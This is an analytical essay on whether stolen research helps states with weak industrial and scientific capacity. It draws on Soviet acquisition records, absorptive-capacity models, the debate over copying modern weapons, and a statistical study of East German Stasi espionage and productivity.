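# Does stolen research help states that lack the expertise and industry to use it?

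## What it would mean for stolen research to help

Stolen research is written knowledge, such as drawings, formulas, test results or computer code, that hackers or spies take without the owner's consent. States have long sought it. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) begins its history with monks who brought the secret of silk-making out of China in the sixth century, and lists George Washington and Alexander Hamilton as supporters of a scheme to obtain British textile secrets. Western governments now accuse Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others, of stealing research on vaccines, weapons and other technology from countries ahead of them. It is harder to establish whether those thefts helped the three states much than whether they took place, because turning a file into a working product takes skill and industry that the file does not supply.

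An intrusion is evidence of what a state wanted, but it doesn't show that the state got it. In *APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020), Britain's cyber-defence agency, the NCSC, warned that a Russian hacking group intended to steal vaccine research. The agency's head saw no reason to believe that the group had succeeded, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *UK says Russia is trying to steal COVID-19 vax data*. Even when a state does obtain the data, it still has to put it to use. Lindsay and Cheung's *From Exploitation to Innovation* (2015) describes a process in which a state acquires the data, its institutions absorb it, and its industry applies it against competitors. Inefficiency at any of these steps can reduce the data's value.

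Soviet records give a rare measure of how much acquired research goes unused. In the 1970s and 1980s the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, collected designers' requests for Western technology and passed them to the intelligence services. Western governments obtained figures from this program, and the US Office of the Secretary of Defense published them in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Between 1976 and 1980 Soviet collectors obtained over 400,000 technical documents and more than 30,000 pieces of hardware, some of them legally. Soviet projects used about half of the hardware and about a fifth of the documents. The hardware may have been more useful because engineers can measure a sample and take it apart.

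### Files, skills and working models

A recipient of research needs absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. For example, students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier, and students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than students starting from nothing. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, apply the same definition to whole countries.

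A recipient must already have, among other things, knowledge that no document contains. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy without loss. A baker's feel for when the dough has been kneaded enough is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work.

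The boundary between the two moves over time. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and laboratory staff now need training on the machine instead. A technology that was once nearly useless to outsiders can therefore become usable even if they have learned little.

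Theft also differs from willing transfer, in which the owner supplies training, people, parts or equipment along with the documents. Japanese and Korean firms caught up with foreign rivals partly through what Cheung and colleagues call know-how contracts, which gave them blueprints, personnel exchanges and access to manufacturing capabilities. A program that advanced with that kind of assistance is poor evidence that stolen research helps.

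This distinction is less clear in real cases. David Lee, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar, downloaded its trade secrets before leaving for a vice-president's post at the Shanghai office of a Japanese competitor. The authorities arrested Lee before the files reached anyone. If the plan had worked, the competitor would have received both the formulas and a person who knew how to use them. Kao and Tadepalli regard an insider who takes files in return for money and a job as typical of many cases. A hacker working from another continent supplies the files without such a person, so estimates of what insiders' thefts are worth may overstate the value of hacking.

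Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the working model, so they are closer to a finished machine than to instructions for building one. A thief can copy weights like any other file and, with the code, needs only suitable computers to run the model. If a lack of skill is what holds back users of stolen designs, stealing weights might partly avoid that problem.

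### Four things that help can mean

A theft can save time or money, make a product better, or lead to a product that would otherwise not exist. It can have some of these effects without the others, and people who argue about espionage often have different ones in mind.

Stolen research can save a state years of work without helping it field weapons sooner, as the Soviet case shows. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter saved their industries about five years of development, along with research that would have cost $55 million in 1980 dollars. The U.S. Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that stolen research saved up to two years on research projects already well advanced and as much as five on those at an early stage. Yet it also concluded that the basic time the Soviet Union needed to field an advanced weapon stayed "about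 the same." The most likely explanation is that designers used the time saved to make weapons more sophisticated rather than to finish them sooner.

Stolen research can also make research cheaper without making the whole program cheaper, because acquiring it costs money. In 1980 the Soviets credited Western technology with saving them roughly 400 million rubles. In the late 1970s they had been reserving around 500 million rubles a year to buy Western documents and one-of-a-kind hardware. The comparison is rough, since the savings cover only part of what the collectors acquired and the Soviets may not have spent the whole reserve. Still, it leaves open whether the effort saved more than it cost or only broke even.

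Improvement in quality shows up more clearly. By the Soviet count, Western material each year raised the technical level of several thousand development projects and eliminated or shortened research stages in more than a thousand. It also changed the technical approach of about a hundred projects and started several hundred on topics that nobody had been considering. The American analysts ranked these last two effects as the most valuable and saving time as the least.

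The strongest claim anyone can make for a theft is that it led to a product that would not otherwise exist, and this is also the hardest claim to support. Documents on the F-18 and the older F-14 prompted Soviet designers to start work on a new radar-guided missile, but a country with a mature missile industry might well have started one anyway. Dennis argues that even a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a determined nuclear program, though it makes early failures more common and the program slower and more expensive. If that is right, a stolen document will usually speed up a product that the state would have developed anyway. But a vaccine is of little use after the epidemic, as is a missile after the war, so when a product has a deadline, saving time can matter as much as making the product possible.

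Some sceptics deny the first two benefits, at least for modern weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that military technology has grown so complex that imitation "no longer saves time or money." That could be true now even if it wasn't true of the Soviet Union in 1980. Even if it is true, stolen research could still improve quality and have several more modest uses.

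One such use is checking one's own work. Soviet standards required designers to compare their hardware with its foreign counterparts at several stages of development, so a Western design was useful for comparison even if nobody copied it. Engineers can use stolen files to avoid dead ends that a competitor has already explored. Files can also reveal a rival's plans. Soviet engineers used the F-18 and F-14 papers to specify equipment for jamming those aircraft's radars, and Kao and Tadepalli recount that a Chinese sprinkler maker obtained the pricing strategy of the American firm Orbit Irrigation and undercut it. A government can also sell or barter a file that its own engineers cannot use, if it finds a buyer. Undercutting a price requires hardly any science, but a team can check its work only if it has a design of its own.

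Stolen research can also do harm. Lavrenty Beria, the Soviet security chief, suspected that the first reports of British and American atomic research were a ploy to draw Soviet science into an expensive dead end, according to *Radioactive Leak* in History Today. A state that cannot test stolen research has to either trust it without checking or leave it unused.

The victim's loss is also not a measure of the thief's gain. Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue at successfully targeted firms fell by about 40% within five years, but found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share in the affected industries.

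### Why the effect is hard to observe

Suppose a program with stolen files finishes in eight years and would have needed ten without them, so the theft saved two years. An outsider with good sources might learn that the program took eight years, but nobody can observe how long it would have taken without the files. Every claim that a theft helped therefore includes a guess about the counterfactual, which is what the program would have achieved on its own and when.

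Secrecy makes it harder to estimate how much stolen research helped, because it hides both thefts and their results. Researchers see only thefts that somebody detected and disclosed, and the undetected ones may be the most useful to the thief. Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 attempted thefts from US firms, of which 126 succeeded, but only 27 of the 164 involved a publicly traded suspect company. Many of the others involved start-ups, small enterprises, universities or government agencies. The economists concluded that their data were too noisy to show what the suspect firms gained. Weapons programs publish even less about their schedules than small companies do.

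Similarity between two products is weak evidence of copying, because people who work on the same problem often reach the same answer. Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of stealing the calculus, but historians now credit both men with inventing it independently. Occasionally the copying is beyond doubt, as when Soviet engineers modelled a microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and kept the digits of the American part number in its name, KR580IK80A. Judging how much the copying helped would also require knowing how long an original Soviet design would have taken, and whether having to produce one would have left Soviet engineers better prepared for the next chip.

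Simple comparisons also mislead, because states steal most where they are behind. *The Farewell Dossier*, a history on the CIA's website, describes how the Soviet leadership rebuilt its technical espionage in 1970 because the country was lagging; in microelectronics it trailed Western standards by more than a decade. Heavy theft alongside backward chips could make theft look useless even if it helped. Comparisons can also make theft look more useful than it was, because governments tend to put money and scientists into the fields they spy on, and espionage can get the credit for what the money and scientists achieved.

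The people who know most also have reasons to distort what they report. A company that sues over stolen secrets calculates its own damages, and a defence ministry arguing for export controls, as the Pentagon was in 1985, benefits from an alarming estimate. Accused governments deny the theft and present the product as native work. Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings from stolen technology to make their own role look more important, although the Office of the Secretary of Defense still thought the totals conservative. Spies can exaggerate too. The Soviet spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov asserted that the physicist Leo Szilard had supplied "very important" information in 1944 about his work at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out that Szilard never worked there, and Russia's own intelligence service denounced Sudoplatov's book.

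These difficulties affect some kinds of evidence less than others. Opened archives are the strongest evidence about a single program because they can contain the stolen papers, the recipients' notes on them and the dates of both, though they are usually decades old. Statistical studies can estimate the average effect of many thefts by comparing victims or beneficiaries with similar firms and industries that theft did not touch, but they miss undetected thefts. Recent indictments, forensic reports and recovered weapons parts can prove access, and sometimes copying, but rarely that the theft saved time. Accusations and boasts without supporting documents are the weakest evidence. Experiments are harder to rank because they separate cause from coincidence better than any archive, but a volunteer working at a laboratory bench differs greatly from a state program.

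### Three different recipients

China accounts for 79% of the cases that Kao and Tadepalli collected. Its industrial base is far larger than that of Russia, Iran or North Korea, so findings about Chinese espionage may not apply to those three countries, which also differ greatly from one another. Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear, missile, aircraft and space industries, so engineers there who receive a stolen weapon design will often have built something similar. It also has long-established virology institutes, but it depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and many machine tools. Iran has a large university system, its own vaccine manufacturers, and experience with missiles, drones and uranium enrichment, but sanctions restrict its access to parts and equipment. North Korea is much poorer and more isolated. It has concentrated its few resources on weapons, conducting six nuclear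 tests between 2006 and 2017. It has little advanced civilian industry in pharmaceuticals or electronics, and its hackers can reach far more research than its factories can use. Absorptive capacity depends on related knowledge, so it varies by field as well as by country. North Korea may be able to make good use of a stolen missile drawing but almost no use of a vaccine process.

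## Why a stolen design may not become a working product

How much a state gains from stolen research depends on how much of it the state's engineers can use. Economists have a formula for a closely related problem. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, modelled companies that do research partly so that they can learn from other people's. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates their equation:

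z = M + γ(θ ΣMⱼ + T)

The left-hand side, z, is the knowledge that a firm adds to its stock in one period. M is the firm's investment in its own research, and ΣMⱼ is the total that all the other firms in the industry invest. θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the other firms' results that gets out despite patents and secrecy. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the available knowledge from other firms and from outside the industry that it can assimilate and exploit. It ranges from 0, where the firm learns only from its own research, to 1, where it also learns everything available from others.

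The equation has no term for theft, but a stock of stolen research, S, can be added to the bracket as an illustration, making it (θ ΣMⱼ + T + S). If S is 100 units of knowledge, a program with γ = 0.6 gains 60 units from the theft, while a program with γ = 0.05 gains only 5 and would have to steal twelve times as much to gain 60.

### What determines the usable share

In the model, γ rises with a firm's own research, though each extra unit of research adds less than the one before. Researchers who work on a problem themselves can recognize a useful result and have some idea what to do with it. Cohen and Levinthal also cite evidence that firms with direct experience of manufacturing are better at spotting and using new information about their products.

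γ falls as the knowledge gets harder to learn. It is harder when the subject is complex, when the field moves fast or builds on a long series of earlier findings, and when little of the knowledge is in writing. Cohen and Levinthal add that outside knowledge is easier to use when its authors had the recipient's needs in mind, as an equipment supplier does and a university laboratory usually doesn't. Stolen files are likely to do badly on this count, because their authors wrote them for colleagues with the same machines and the same suppliers. At the opposite extreme is information that anyone can use without special expertise, and there a firm's own research makes no difference to γ.

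Dreyfus models these relationships with the formula γ = 1 − e^(−M/d), where M is the program's own research and d is the difficulty of the knowledge. A program reaches γ = 0.6 when M is about 0.92 of d, and γ = 0.05 when M is about 0.05 of d. The stronger program in the illustration therefore does about eighteen times as much research as the weaker one and gets twelve times as much out of the stolen files. Dreyfus chose the curve for its convenient shape and did not fit it to data, so the numbers only illustrate how γ, M and d are related.

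The formula also implies that theft makes a state's own research more valuable, because each extra unit of M raises the usable share of a larger stock of knowledge. A government that understood this would respond to a successful theft by spending more on its own laboratories, but governments may well spend less. Lindsay and Cheung warn that relying too much on economic espionage could hold China back, and East German records suggest that stolen technology displaced some research there.

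Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. The results mostly fit. Spending rose with the relevance of basic sciences such as physics and chemistry, whose findings aren't tailored to a firm's needs, but not with the relevance of the applied sciences as a group. Computer science looked more like a basic science, perhaps because it was moving so quickly. The test is indirect, since it measures spending rather than learning, and any value of γ for a weapons program is still a guess.

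Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, find two faults in the 1989 equation that matter for theft. One is that the usable share does not depend on how much there is to absorb, so the hundred-thousandth stolen document adds as much usable knowledge as the first. That is hard to believe when an organization has a limited number of engineers to read them, and Soviet projects left most of their acquired documents unused. Leahy and Neary discuss an alternative in which usable knowledge grows more slowly than the number of documents. When difficulty is at the midpoint of its scale, four times as many documents yield only twice as much usable knowledge.

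The other fault is in how Cohen and Levinthal treat very hard material. They assume that the harder the knowledge, the more an extra unit of a firm's own research helps the firm absorb it. Leahy and Neary point out that this cannot hold at every level of difficulty, because a little more research changes nothing where absorption is impossible. Extra research would then help most with moderately difficult knowledge. If so, a weak program's modest laboratories would be more useful with a stolen design a generation behind the frontier than with the newest one. Its spies may still prefer to steal the newest design to impress their superiors.

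### From the file to the product

A theft can fail at any of Lindsay and Cheung's three steps (acquisition, absorption and application), even if the hackers do their job perfectly.

A state has to know which research is worth stealing. Cohen and Levinthal use the term "lockout" for what happens when a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, no longer notices which developments matter, and so sees no reason to invest again. Returning to the field also becomes more expensive every year. A state in this position will write poor requests for its spies. Even the right files may be hard to use. Mauro Gilli, who co-wrote *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, told the journalist Gady that stolen designs can be out of date, lack technical details, or contain instructions that outsiders can't understand. They may also leave out how to make a material or how to fit the parts together. Gilli still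 thought it "much better to have them" than not.

The next step, absorption, depends partly on getting the research to people who can use it. Organizations often rely on what Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers, people who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. Even a brilliant gatekeeper is of little use if the colleagues don't know enough to understand the explanation. When it isn't clear who could use a piece of information, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing many people to it. An intelligence service will want to limit the number of readers, because each additional one may reveal the source. Hiring outside experts helps less than one might expect, because much of what they need to know is specific to the organization and can be learned only by working there.

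In the last step, application, a state that understands a stolen design must still manufacture the product. Cheung and colleagues distinguish potential absorptive capacity, the ability to obtain and understand foreign knowledge, from realized absorptive capacity, the ability to turn it into output. In their view, China had plenty of potential capacity between the 1950s and the 1990s but too little realized capacity. Their main example is the Spey, a British jet engine that powered Britain's version of the F-4 Phantom fighter. In 1975 the Xian Aero-Engine Company bought a licence to produce it, acquired advanced machine tools and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. China still took nearly three decades to acquire the engine and turn it into a Chinese product, the Qinling II, much longer than Western and Russian companies take to develop a whole new generation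 of engines.

The Spey was a willing transfer, so a hacker who stole the same drawings would have started with far less. But the delay makes the engine look harder to copy than it was. According to Cheung and colleagues, Chinese authorities began seriously trying to absorb foreign technology only at the end of the 1990s, and a better-run effort might have finished years earlier. Lindsay and Cheung's third step also includes success against competitors, and a 1960s engine that reaches production around the turn of the century has lost much of its value, even if it works well.

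A second illustration shows the combined effect of weakness at several stages. Suppose a program has to get through five stages: design, materials, components, assembly and testing. Each stage succeeds or fails independently, and the program fails if any stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the five stages' chances. Stolen files raise the chance of success at the design stage from 0.3 to 0.9 and do nothing for the other four. If a program can repeat a failed stage, the average number of attempts needed at that stage is one divided by its chance of success. The table therefore also gives the average total number of attempts for a program that keeps trying.

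| Chance at each of the other four stages | Overall success without theft | Overall success with theft | Average attempts without theft | Average attempts with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 59% | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.14% | 23.3 | 21.1 |

If each program gets one try, theft triples the chance of success in both rows. The strong program gains 39 percentage points. The weak program gains about a tenth of a point, so even with a perfect stolen design, its chance of success stays below 0.2 percent.

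If the programs can keep trying, the theft saves each of them 2.2 attempts, which is 29% of the strong program's work and just under 10% of the weak program's. This version is closer to Dennis's view that missing skills delay a determined program but seldom stop it. The one-try version suits products with a deadline, such as a vaccine in an epidemic. The example also shows why willing transfer helps much more than theft. A partner who raised the chance of success at all five stages to 0.9 would raise the weak program's overall chance to 59%, whereas a stolen file usually improves only one or two stages.

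### Have weapons become too complex to copy?

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers can grow quickly because they borrow technology that others paid to invent. Aghion and Jaravel express this idea in a simple model in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. Let a be a country's productivity as a fraction of the leader's, and μ the intensity with which it imitates. Imitation then adds μ(1/a − 1) to its growth rate. The term in brackets is 1 for a country at half the leader's productivity and 9 for a country at a tenth, so at the same μ the less productive country gains nine times as much growth from imitation.

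But μ may differ between the two countries. Aghion and Jaravel describe models in which the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up. If the country at a tenth of the leader's level has less than a ninth of the other country's μ, it loses its advantage. So the theory allows either outcome, depending on how fast the ability to imitate declines as the gap widens.

In 1905 the Japanese navy consisted mostly of British-made warships. By 1912–13, according to Gilli and Gilli, Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Imitators of that period avoided the inventors' mistakes and saved money on research, which they could spend on improvements.

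Gilli and Gilli think this period is over. They argue that an imitator gains an advantage only if it can develop or acquire the necessary industrial capabilities fairly easily, and if the innovator's know-how spreads. Growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 has 5.6 million.

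Adding parts also adds ways for them to interfere with one another. Five hundred parts can form about 125,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts can form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find out which ones do. Mauro Gilli gave Gady the example of a flawless component that corrodes because of an electrochemical reaction with its neighbour. A drawing of the component would not show the problem. Knowledge of such problems is spread across people in many teams and companies, each of whom knows only a small part. Andrea Gilli said in the same interview that this is why kidnapping one key engineer, as villains do in films, no longer works.

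The brothers support the argument with two cases. Britain's big-gun battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906. Germany faced serious obstacles but closed the gap quickly, and its first ship of the type entered service in 1909. A century later, China set out to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, and the brothers judged it inferior. They argue that if copying were still easy, China should have succeeded, because it could draw on foreign investment, trade and a huge espionage campaign. Engines were a particular problem. According to Mauro Gilli, as of 2019 China had worked on military turbofans since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests for reasons its engineers could not find.

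Two cases are not enough to establish the argument, because Germany and China differed in more than the complexity of what they copied. Germany before the First World War was already one of the world's leading producers of steel and machinery, so its γ for battleships was probably high. China was in a much weaker position in aviation when it began developing stealth fighters. The contrast could mean that weapons have become harder to copy, or only that Germany was better prepared. Under either explanation, Iran or North Korea would probably struggle to turn a stolen design into a working weapon.

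Other scholars think that modern technology makes copying easier. The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that military technology could become "increasingly 'lootable'" as it draws more on the commercial sector. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh later responded to the brothers in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). According to an article in China-US Focus, imitation lets China produce new hardware faster and more cheaply than the United States can, though a country can waste the opportunity that backwardness offers.

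In The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019), Robert Farley thought the brothers' thesis could transform the study of how military technology spreads. But he objected to judging China only against the United States. China may trail the United States in stealth, but it came from behind to overtake every other country, which does not look like failed imitation.

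The brothers replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*. They were struck by how slowly stealth had spread even though so much about it was public. A Soviet physicist's 1962 journal article had explained how to reduce radar reflections. Russia and China had both examined the wreck of an F-117, a stealth aircraft that the United States lost over Serbia in the 1990s, and China had been stealing stealth secrets since the 2000s. The brothers also argued that a second-best weapon may be worth little. A few badly tightened fasteners can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, so the final improvements are both the most expensive and the most important. Their other example was the J-15, an older Chinese naval fighter with engines so weak that it had to leave its carrier with half its fuel or half its missiles.

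This answers the brothers' question of whether China could match the United States, but it does not show that foreign research failed to help China. A country may find the second-best stealth fighter in the world very useful if its likely opponents have none, and the brothers acknowledge that tactics and electronic warfare can partly make up for an inferior aircraft. Most states that steal research are not trying to overtake the United States, so it is better to compare what they build with what they could have built alone.

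The brothers' list of flaws in Chinese aircraft is also out of date. China has since displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, and two new tailless combat aircraft were seen flying in December 2024. In May 2025 Pakistan flew Chinese-built J-10C fighters against India and reported shooting down several Indian aircraft. India acknowledged losses but did not give a number. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion article in The Spectator, opens with a Pakistani officer's remark about the kills and argues that China has caught up with Western technology or even passed it.

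The battle is weak evidence for a claim that broad. The J-10C is not a stealth aircraft, and missiles, radar and training all affected the result. The J-20 and the F-22 have not met in combat, so any ranking of the two rests on estimates. If the J-20 now matches the F-22, China needed many years and a lot of money to get there. That would still fit the brothers' main claim, since both told Gady that imitation remains possible but takes much longer than it used to. It would fit less well with the idea that a state can take the lead by stealing designs.

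It is harder to say how much of China's progress came from theft. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology with most of its military's current capabilities, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the strategy's limits. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2014 testimony, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, says Chinese products improved through foreign technology combined with better domestic production. It names foreign direct investment as the largest source of technology transfer, and says manufacturing improved because skills came with it. In terms of the 1989 equation, foreign companies were raising China's γ while its spies were adding to S. Russia, Iran and North Korea have had much less such help from Western companies, so China's record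 probably overstates what theft alone could do for them.

### When skill moves into the machine

γ can also rise without any effort by the recipient, because technologies become easier to use as they age. The cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, is a good example. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but Dennis reports that other laboratories often could not build one without somebody who had worked there. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a company can buy a synchrotron, a more sophisticated accelerator, for industrial work.

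PCR, the method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands," shows how this happens. In each cycle, heat separates DNA's two strands, and as the mixture cools an enzyme builds a matching strand for each. Every cycle can double the amount of DNA, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. In the mid-1980s technicians moved tubes by hand between baths at different temperatures and added fresh enzyme in every cycle because the heat destroyed it. Small lapses in timing or temperature could ruin the result. Then laboratories adopted a heat-resistant enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium, and manufacturers began selling programmable machines that change the temperature automatically.

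On Dreyfus's curve, cutting a technique's difficulty to an eighteenth raises γ from 0.05 to 0.6, even if the recipient does no more research. But a thief with a PCR protocol now depends on whoever supplies the machine and the enzyme, and a state under sanctions may find the machine harder to get than the protocol. Users also still need some skills that the machine doesn't replace, such as designing the short pieces of DNA that start the reaction and keeping samples free of contamination.

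3D printing could do something similar for weapons parts. Andrea Gilli told Gady that it might make some components easier to reproduce, because it puts technical details into a digital file and relies on standard equipment. Gilli did not expect it to produce the most difficult components, let alone whole engines or radars, and a printed American part could still cause problems in a Chinese aircraft. Limited demand may also hold this process back. Companies had good reason to build the skill of copying DNA into a product because thousands of laboratories wanted to do it. Very few customers want to assemble a stealth fighter, and the companies that know how don't want to make it easier for others.

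## What statistics show about the returns to espionage

Nobody has measured γ for a weapons program, but economists have used the records of one spy service to estimate what stolen research was worth to a country's industry. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, ran informants in the West, most of them salaried, mid-ranking engineers and scientists. Its officers logged the technical material from these informants in an electronic database called SIRA, which survived the fall of the regime by luck. The database lists 189,725 items that arrived between 1968 and 1989, with a date, a source and a few keywords for each.

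In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database to estimate that, without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. They explained the method at length in an earlier version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), which gave a smaller estimate. The 2017 figures imply that East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989. A loss of 13.3% would have left it at about 30%.

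### From spy reports to productivity

The study measures total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If two factories have equally many workers and the same machines, and one makes twice as much, its TFP is twice as high. TFP is a rough measure of technology, because it also reflects management and how often workers stand idle for lack of parts. Glitz and Meyersson calculated its growth for 16 industries in each half of Germany with a standard formula:

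growth in TFP = growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker

If output per worker rises by 10% while capital per worker rises by 15%, the extra capital accounts for about five percentage points of the increase and total factor productivity (TFP) for the other five.

The economists used keywords to match the spies' material with industries. They assigned as many of the 2,000 most frequent keywords as they could, such as "Microelectronics" to computers and electronics and "Chemistry" to chemicals. This placed 151,627 items in at least one industry, about two-thirds of them in computers and electronics.

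Glitz and Meyersson then tested whether an industry that received many items in one three-year period caught up with its West German counterpart in the next three years. In the 2017 version their preferred estimate is:

change in ln(W/E) = −0.049 × S/Y + other influences

W/E is West German TFP divided by East German TFP in the same industry. S is the number of items received, and Y is East German output in millions of euros. The minus sign means that the gap narrowed more where more items had arrived. The equation also includes the initial gap, the difference in patent applications as a proxy for each side's own research, and fixed effects for industry and year, which remove steady differences between industries and anything that affected the whole economy at once. An industry that received one standard deviation more material, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap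 by about 6.9 percentage points more over three years. In the published version the figure is 7.3 points, according to a summary by ITIF, an American technology think tank.

Some of this correlation may come from government investment in the industries that the Stasi targeted rather than from the stolen material. The correlation can also understate the benefit of espionage, because when West German firms invent unusually fast, spies find more to steal even as the gap widens.

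The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes the amount of stolen material for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. Glitz and Meyersson tried two. The first was the amount each industry would have received if the informants of 1970 had kept supplying the same mix of subjects, and it changed the estimate from −0.049 to −0.066. The second was the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired, changed jobs or come close to exposure, and it gave an estimate of −0.121. Both differences from the original estimate are small enough to be due to chance.

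The instruments are imperfect because the Stasi also chose where to place its early informants, and an industry important enough to infiltrate by 1970 may have received extra money for the next twenty years. Electronics is the most likely case, since the leadership set out in the 1970s to make East Germany a world leader in computers. But excluding electronics only changes the main estimate to −0.043.

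Other Western countries provide a further check, because East Germany did not share its stolen material with them. If the spies had targeted industries where West Germany was slowing down, France and Sweden should also have caught up in those industries. Glitz and Meyersson ran the same test on 18 countries and found no sign of this. For all 18 together, the effect on output per worker was −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.038 for East Germany. But the results for individual countries are noisy, and seven were larger in size than East Germany's, three in the same direction and four in the opposite one.

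Sixteen industries are also very few for this kind of statistics, so Glitz and Meyersson added a stricter significance test designed for small numbers of groups. If espionage had no effect, a TFP result as strong as theirs would turn up about 1% of the time. For output per worker, which requires no assumptions about capital, the figure is about 12%, which economists wouldn't normally call significant.

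The overall estimate has changed a good deal too. In 2017 the economists put the effect at 6.3 "percentage points" of the productivity gap, but their calculation makes it 6.3 percent of the ratio of West to East German productivity. That means East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been about 6% lower without espionage. The later, published estimate is 13.3%, more than twice as large. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a policy paper, converts the 2017 estimate into about 0.3% of extra income a year. By the same arithmetic, the published estimate comes to about 0.7% a year over two decades. Either would be a real gain, but a small one compared with the gap, since West Germany was nearly three times as productive as East Germany.

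### Which thefts paid off

The 2017 version also shows where stolen research helped most. Glitz and Meyersson sorted their observations into four groups by how far the East German industry was behind at the start:

| Initial gap with West Germany | Effect of stolen items on the gap |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Largest quarter | −0.032 (could be zero) |

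Relative to output, a stolen item was worth about twelve times as much to the industries closest to the West German level as to those furthest behind. This is what the theory of absorptive capacity predicts, and it is the best statistical evidence that weak recipients gain less from theft. Earlier studies of ordinary research, by contrast, found higher returns in industries further from the frontier. A state that is far behind may therefore gain more by spending additional money on research than on espionage.

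Electronics was far behind and received a great deal of stolen material, so another possible explanation is that engineers already had more than they could read and each additional document added little. Leahy and Neary's objection to the Cohen and Levinthal formula would predict this. However, the relationship between stolen items and catching up is close to a straight line over most of its range, which counts against this explanation.

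Most of the effect also came from a small number of items. From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded incoming material from one to five and gave the top grade, "very valuable," to only 2.8% of items. When Glitz and Meyersson separated the grades, the top one had an effect of −3.6 per item relative to output, more than seventy times the average for all items. The next two grades made up about 90% of the graded material and had no detectable effect.

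The results do not follow the grades neatly. Items in the low-value grade seemed to help somewhat, and items that evaluators had explicitly left ungraded were associated with a wider gap. The economists also had to fill in many missing grades from each informant's average. Still, the top grade differs so much from the rest that these problems are unlikely to explain the difference. The Soviet figures, in which projects used about a fifth of the documents, are also consistent with only a few items mattering out of a large volume of material.

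Stolen research also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received one standard deviation more stolen material filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output over the next three years, a drop equal to half the East German average. Part of this drop may not reflect less research, because a firm that copies a Western chip can patent little of the result, even if its engineers worked hard on it. But archival evidence also suggests that spying replaced some research. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, the Stasi estimated that its spying had saved about 75 million East German marks in research spending.

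Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany without espionage, once with patenting at its actual level and once with the extra patenting they estimated would have occurred. The extra patenting made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost without espionage. Espionage therefore still brought a net benefit, but East Germans would have achieved about a quarter of its apparent gains through their own research. That share may be too low, because the simulation stops in 1989 and the harm from neglecting research can take longer to appear.

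### Two verdicts on the Stasi

Glitz and Meyersson regard East Germany's espionage program as a success. Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files on and off for eight years, thought its scientific spying was mostly futile as a way of overtaking the West, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Seductions of Snooping*. She believed that a scientific establishment built on pirated technology "can never be a leader" and that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation.

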